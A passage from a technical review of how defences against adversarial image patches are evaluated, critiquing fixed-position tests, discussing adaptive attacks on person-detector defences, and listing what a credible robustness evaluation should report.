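Testing only the corners leaves out nearly every position an attacker could use. On a 224-by-224 image, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide and has 41,209 possible positions, only four of them corners. ImageNet photographs usually show the object nearer the middle. In PatchMap, a 50-pixel patch that fooled a classifier on 32% of images at a fixed position could fool it on 84% at the best position.

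Placing patches in the corners is an especially mild test of band voting. The two left-hand patches share the same columns, as do the two on the right, and bands that run off one edge continue at the other. Four 22-pixel patches therefore act like one strip 44 pixels wide, which touches 62 of the 224 bands if each band is 19 pixels wide. The same patches in separate columns could touch 160 bands, leaving only 64 that the attacker can't influence.

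The scores are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Robust accuracy requires a lead of $2\Delta$ votes, as a certificate does, but the formula for $\Delta$ covers only one patch and ignores the filter, which can spread a patch's influence to neighbouring pixels. Clean accuracy should not depend on the patches unless the system changes too, yet it falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as the patches change, and the paper doesn't explain why. Khanal and colleagues also report no attack designed against the filter. The results suggest that the filter helps against ordinary patches in the corners, but they don't show whether it helps in harder cases.

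Other tests fix the position as well. *NAPPure* (2025) places a 50-by-50 patch in the centre of each of 512 ImageNet images. A defence that does well on this test could still fail at other positions, though the centre is probably harder to defend than a corner.

### A fuller test

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested their own defence for person detectors with three different adaptive attacks. They assumed the attacker knows the whole system and reported the defence's lowest score. They also attacked the rival defences adaptively, so the comparison doesn't favour their own.

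Testing the defence with only one attack could have missed its lowest score, both with and without adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% under two of the three attacks and 59% under the third. With adversarial training, that third attack was the weakest, and the lowest score was 88%.

Even this defence's score fell from 88% to 62% against a patch that covers more of the body. The larger patch also bends with the wearer's shirt, so size may not explain the whole drop.

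### Are such defences worth using?

The best argument for defences without a proof is that few certificates cover patches that take up 10% or more of the image, which an attacker can easily use. Many attackers will also use a ready-made pattern and know nothing about the defence. A cleaning step that takes little compute may work well against them, as the low success of the older toaster patch against three of the defences suggests.

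The argument against defences without a proof is that nobody knows how far their accuracy could fall under attack, and test scores have often turned out to be much too high. Attackers can study published code and buy the same products as everyone else, so a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. An empirical defence seems reasonable as an extra obstacle, but not as the main reason to trust a system that someone has a strong motive to fool.

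A credible test would report at least the following:

- **The threat model.** This includes what the attacker knows, the patch's side in pixels, the image size, and the number and shape of the patches.
- **The undefended baseline.** Accuracy with and without the defence, on both clean and attacked images, shows whether the defence helps at all.
- **Several adaptive attacks on the final version.** An image should count as safe only if it survives all of them.
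- **A range of sizes.** Some should be well above those the developer used for training or tuning.
- **Positions chosen by the attacker.** A random or fixed position can be reported as well, but not instead.
- **Unfamiliar patches.** *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), for example, tests patch detectors on patterns missing from their training data, and also with added noise.
- **Evidence that the attack works.** Success should rise with larger patches and longer searches. If accuracy stays high even when the patch covers most of the picture, the attack is probably broken.
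- **The number of images and the time per image.** Public code lets other people try attacks that the developer did not think of.
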